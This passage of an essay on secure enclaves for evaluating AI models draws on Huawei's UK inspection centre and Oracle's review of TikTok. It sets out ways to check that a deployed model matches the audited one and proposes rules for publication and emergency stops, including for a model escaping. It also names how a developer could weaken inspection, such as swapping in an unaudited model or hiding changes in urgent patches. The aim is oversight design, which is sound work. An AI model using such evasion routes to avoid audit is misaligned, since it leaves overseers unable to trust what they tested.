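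The inspectors also had trouble showing that they had read the right code. Network equipment runs a binary, a file that a program called a compiler produces from the source code. A different compiler version or setting can produce a different binary from the same source, so an inspector could approve the source code while the phone networks ran something else. The NCSC wanted the centre to be able to rebuild each binary from the source code it held and show that the result matched the one installed in Britain, according to Capacity Media. In 2020, ten years after the centre opened, Huawei met the NCSC's standard for eight product builds. It promised to extend this to all officially released versions of the network products it sold in Britain from that December.

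Huawei still had some practical control. The centre's director could hire staff and spend money only under a letter of authority from Huawei, and the letter lapsed on 21 December 2020 before Huawei issued a new one. Huawei was also late delivering six of the nine pieces of hardware requested that year. The board accepted that the late deliveries had not harmed the work, but it was more concerned about a contractual matter that had limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined. A developer could weaken an enclave in the same ways, by renewing the operator's authority late, delivering checkpoints slowly or limiting which models the enclave covers.

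In May 2019 the US put Huawei's British company, including the centre, on a trade blacklist, which made the centre less productive. In November 2020 Huawei moved the centre into a separate company that was not on the list. By then the NCSC had advised phone companies to stop buying some Huawei products, because new US rules made it harder for the inspectors to vouch for them. The British government had also announced, in July 2020, that Huawei equipment would be removed from the country's 5G networks by 2027. An enclave operator should be a separate company from the start, so that sanctions against a developer don't automatically apply to the people inspecting its models.

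### Oracle's inspection of TikTok

In the United States, a commercial cloud company took the inspector's place. American officials feared that China could use TikTok, then owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, to collect Americans' data or secretly change what they saw. TikTok responded with Project Texas, a $1.5 billion plan, according to Platformer's *A visit to TikTok's transparency center*. A new subsidiary would control American users' data, and the cloud company Oracle would host the American service and inspect its source code. According to Lawfare, the subsidiary's board would report to CFIUS, the government committee that reviews foreign investment, rather than to ByteDance.

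Oracle got access in stages. In August 2022 it began "regular vetting and validation" of the models that recommend and moderate videos, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2022). In January 2023 TikTok opened a secure centre in Maryland for reading source code. BNN Bloomberg reported that by May, Oracle had inspected portions of the code and was still waiting for full access. TikTok (2025) later said that Oracle and other inspectors could see all of it, including the recommendation algorithms. That access does not mean that anyone finished reading the code. An announcement about the other inspectors, published by Chambers, described the service as "hundreds of thousands of microservices", or small connected programs.

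The government had already rejected the plan when Congress passed a law in 2024 requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok or lose access to American app stores and hosting. The D.C. Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, upheld the law that December and set out the government's reasons for rejecting the plan. TikTok had proposed that Oracle finish its first review in 180 days, but officials doubted that the review would be adequate, even with Oracle's resources. They also concluded that China could influence the service through its commercial features even if Oracle verified every line of code. ByteDance would still write the software, and the government did not trust it to follow the agreement.

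In January 2026 a new joint venture took over TikTok's American service. Fortune (2026) described it as largely following Project Texas, differing mainly in ownership. ByteDance kept 19.9%, and Oracle bought 15% and took a board seat, according to Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*. The venture now reviews the source code itself, "assisted by" Oracle, and keeps the recommendation algorithm in Oracle's cloud. In August the White House lifted its ban on TikTok on government devices because ownership had changed, according to China Money Network's *TikTok Ban Lifted on US Government Devices Amid Ownership Shift* (2026).

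Oracle thus became host, security partner and part-owner of the same service, and would lose money if it found something serious enough to drive users away. The public cannot easily judge its work. In a May 2026 letter to Oracle, the Democratic senator Ed Markey wrote that the company had refused repeated requests to brief his staff. He was still asking whether Oracle's employees would read the code at all, and whether anyone had finished reviewing the code ByteDance had licensed to the venture (Markey, 2026).

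### Is the inspected model the one people use?

Weights should be easier to match than Huawei's software, because a developer can copy them to its servers without compiling them. OpenSSF (2025), an open-source security group, describes a standard that lists a digital fingerprint for every file in a model and puts one signature on the whole list. If the enclave and the public service load files with the same fingerprints, they are using the same weights.

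But developers often compress a model before serving it. Rounding a weight from 0.7312 to 0.73 may barely affect the replies, but it completely changes the file's fingerprint. An individual's draft submitted to the IETF, the body that sets internet standards, proposes a signed record that ties a compressed model to the original and limits the error in each layer. The developer's servers would also sign every reply with a key linked to the fingerprint of the weights. Small errors could still alter behaviour that matters to evaluators, so they should repeat their most important tests on the compressed version.

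The technology is not yet in routine use. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* lists a check against swapping an audited model for an unaudited one as a possible future feature of OpenMined's software. Until then, an evaluator could ask the developer to run its public service briefly in a TEE and provide the attestation, or could send the same prompts to the audited model and the public service and compare the probabilities of each word. This comparison would catch a careless substitution more reliably than a deliberate one.

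Matching weights would not show that a model's behaviour is unchanged, because a developer can alter it through standing instructions, filters and tools, which are all outside the weights. Officials were unconvinced by a complete review of TikTok's code for much the same reason. The record should therefore list the instructions, filters and tools too, and expire when the developer changes any of them. Markey suggested that someone could hide malicious code in an urgent security patch, which reviewers are under pressure to approve quickly. A developer could release an urgent fix to its model at once, but should not describe the new version as inspected until the evaluators have tested it.

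### Who can publish, and who breaks a deadlock?

Huawei paid for its inspectors and had a seat on their board, yet the public could read their criticism every year. The board agreed its 2021 report unanimously and put nothing in a secret annex. The government chaired the board and could restrict Huawei's sales in Britain, so Huawei had a strong reason to keep cooperating after a bad report. That leverage probably mattered more than the inspectors' formal independence. An AI developer that volunteers for an enclave has no such reason to keep cooperating, which makes a written right to publish more important.

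That right should belong to the evaluators. If a board publishes the report instead, a majority should be enough to approve it, and members who disagree could add their own statement. Requiring unanimity would give the developer's representative a veto.

The parties also need to settle in advance what happens when they disagree. TikTok's proposal included what the company called a "kill switch", which would have let the government temporarily shut down the American service. TikTok's witness said the government could use it if TikTok ran unreviewed code or broke the rules on protected data. The government's witness objected that the switch gave officials far from complete discretion to act on their own assessment of the danger. After more than two years of negotiation, the two sides still disagreed about whether the power was adequate.

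An enclave could have different rules for starting a project and stopping a session. Starting a project would require the developer and one other key holder. Any key holder, or the operator, could stop a session immediately, because a vote could take too long if someone were stealing the weights or a model were escaping. The stop would end after a set period, such as 72 hours, unless two of the three key holders confirmed it. During the stop, the evaluators' files would stay in the enclave, encrypted with a key that only the evaluators held, and the evaluators could still publish any results that had already passed review.

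The developer might still refuse to release its part of the key after losing the vote. A person or panel outside all three organisations should settle the dispute within a fixed time. In OpenAI's embedded programme, by contrast, appeals end with a committee of the board of OpenAI's own foundation. Under a voluntary contract, the outside panel could not force a developer to decrypt its weights, but it could make the developer pay for the unfinished work and let the evaluators publish the developer's stated reason for refusing.
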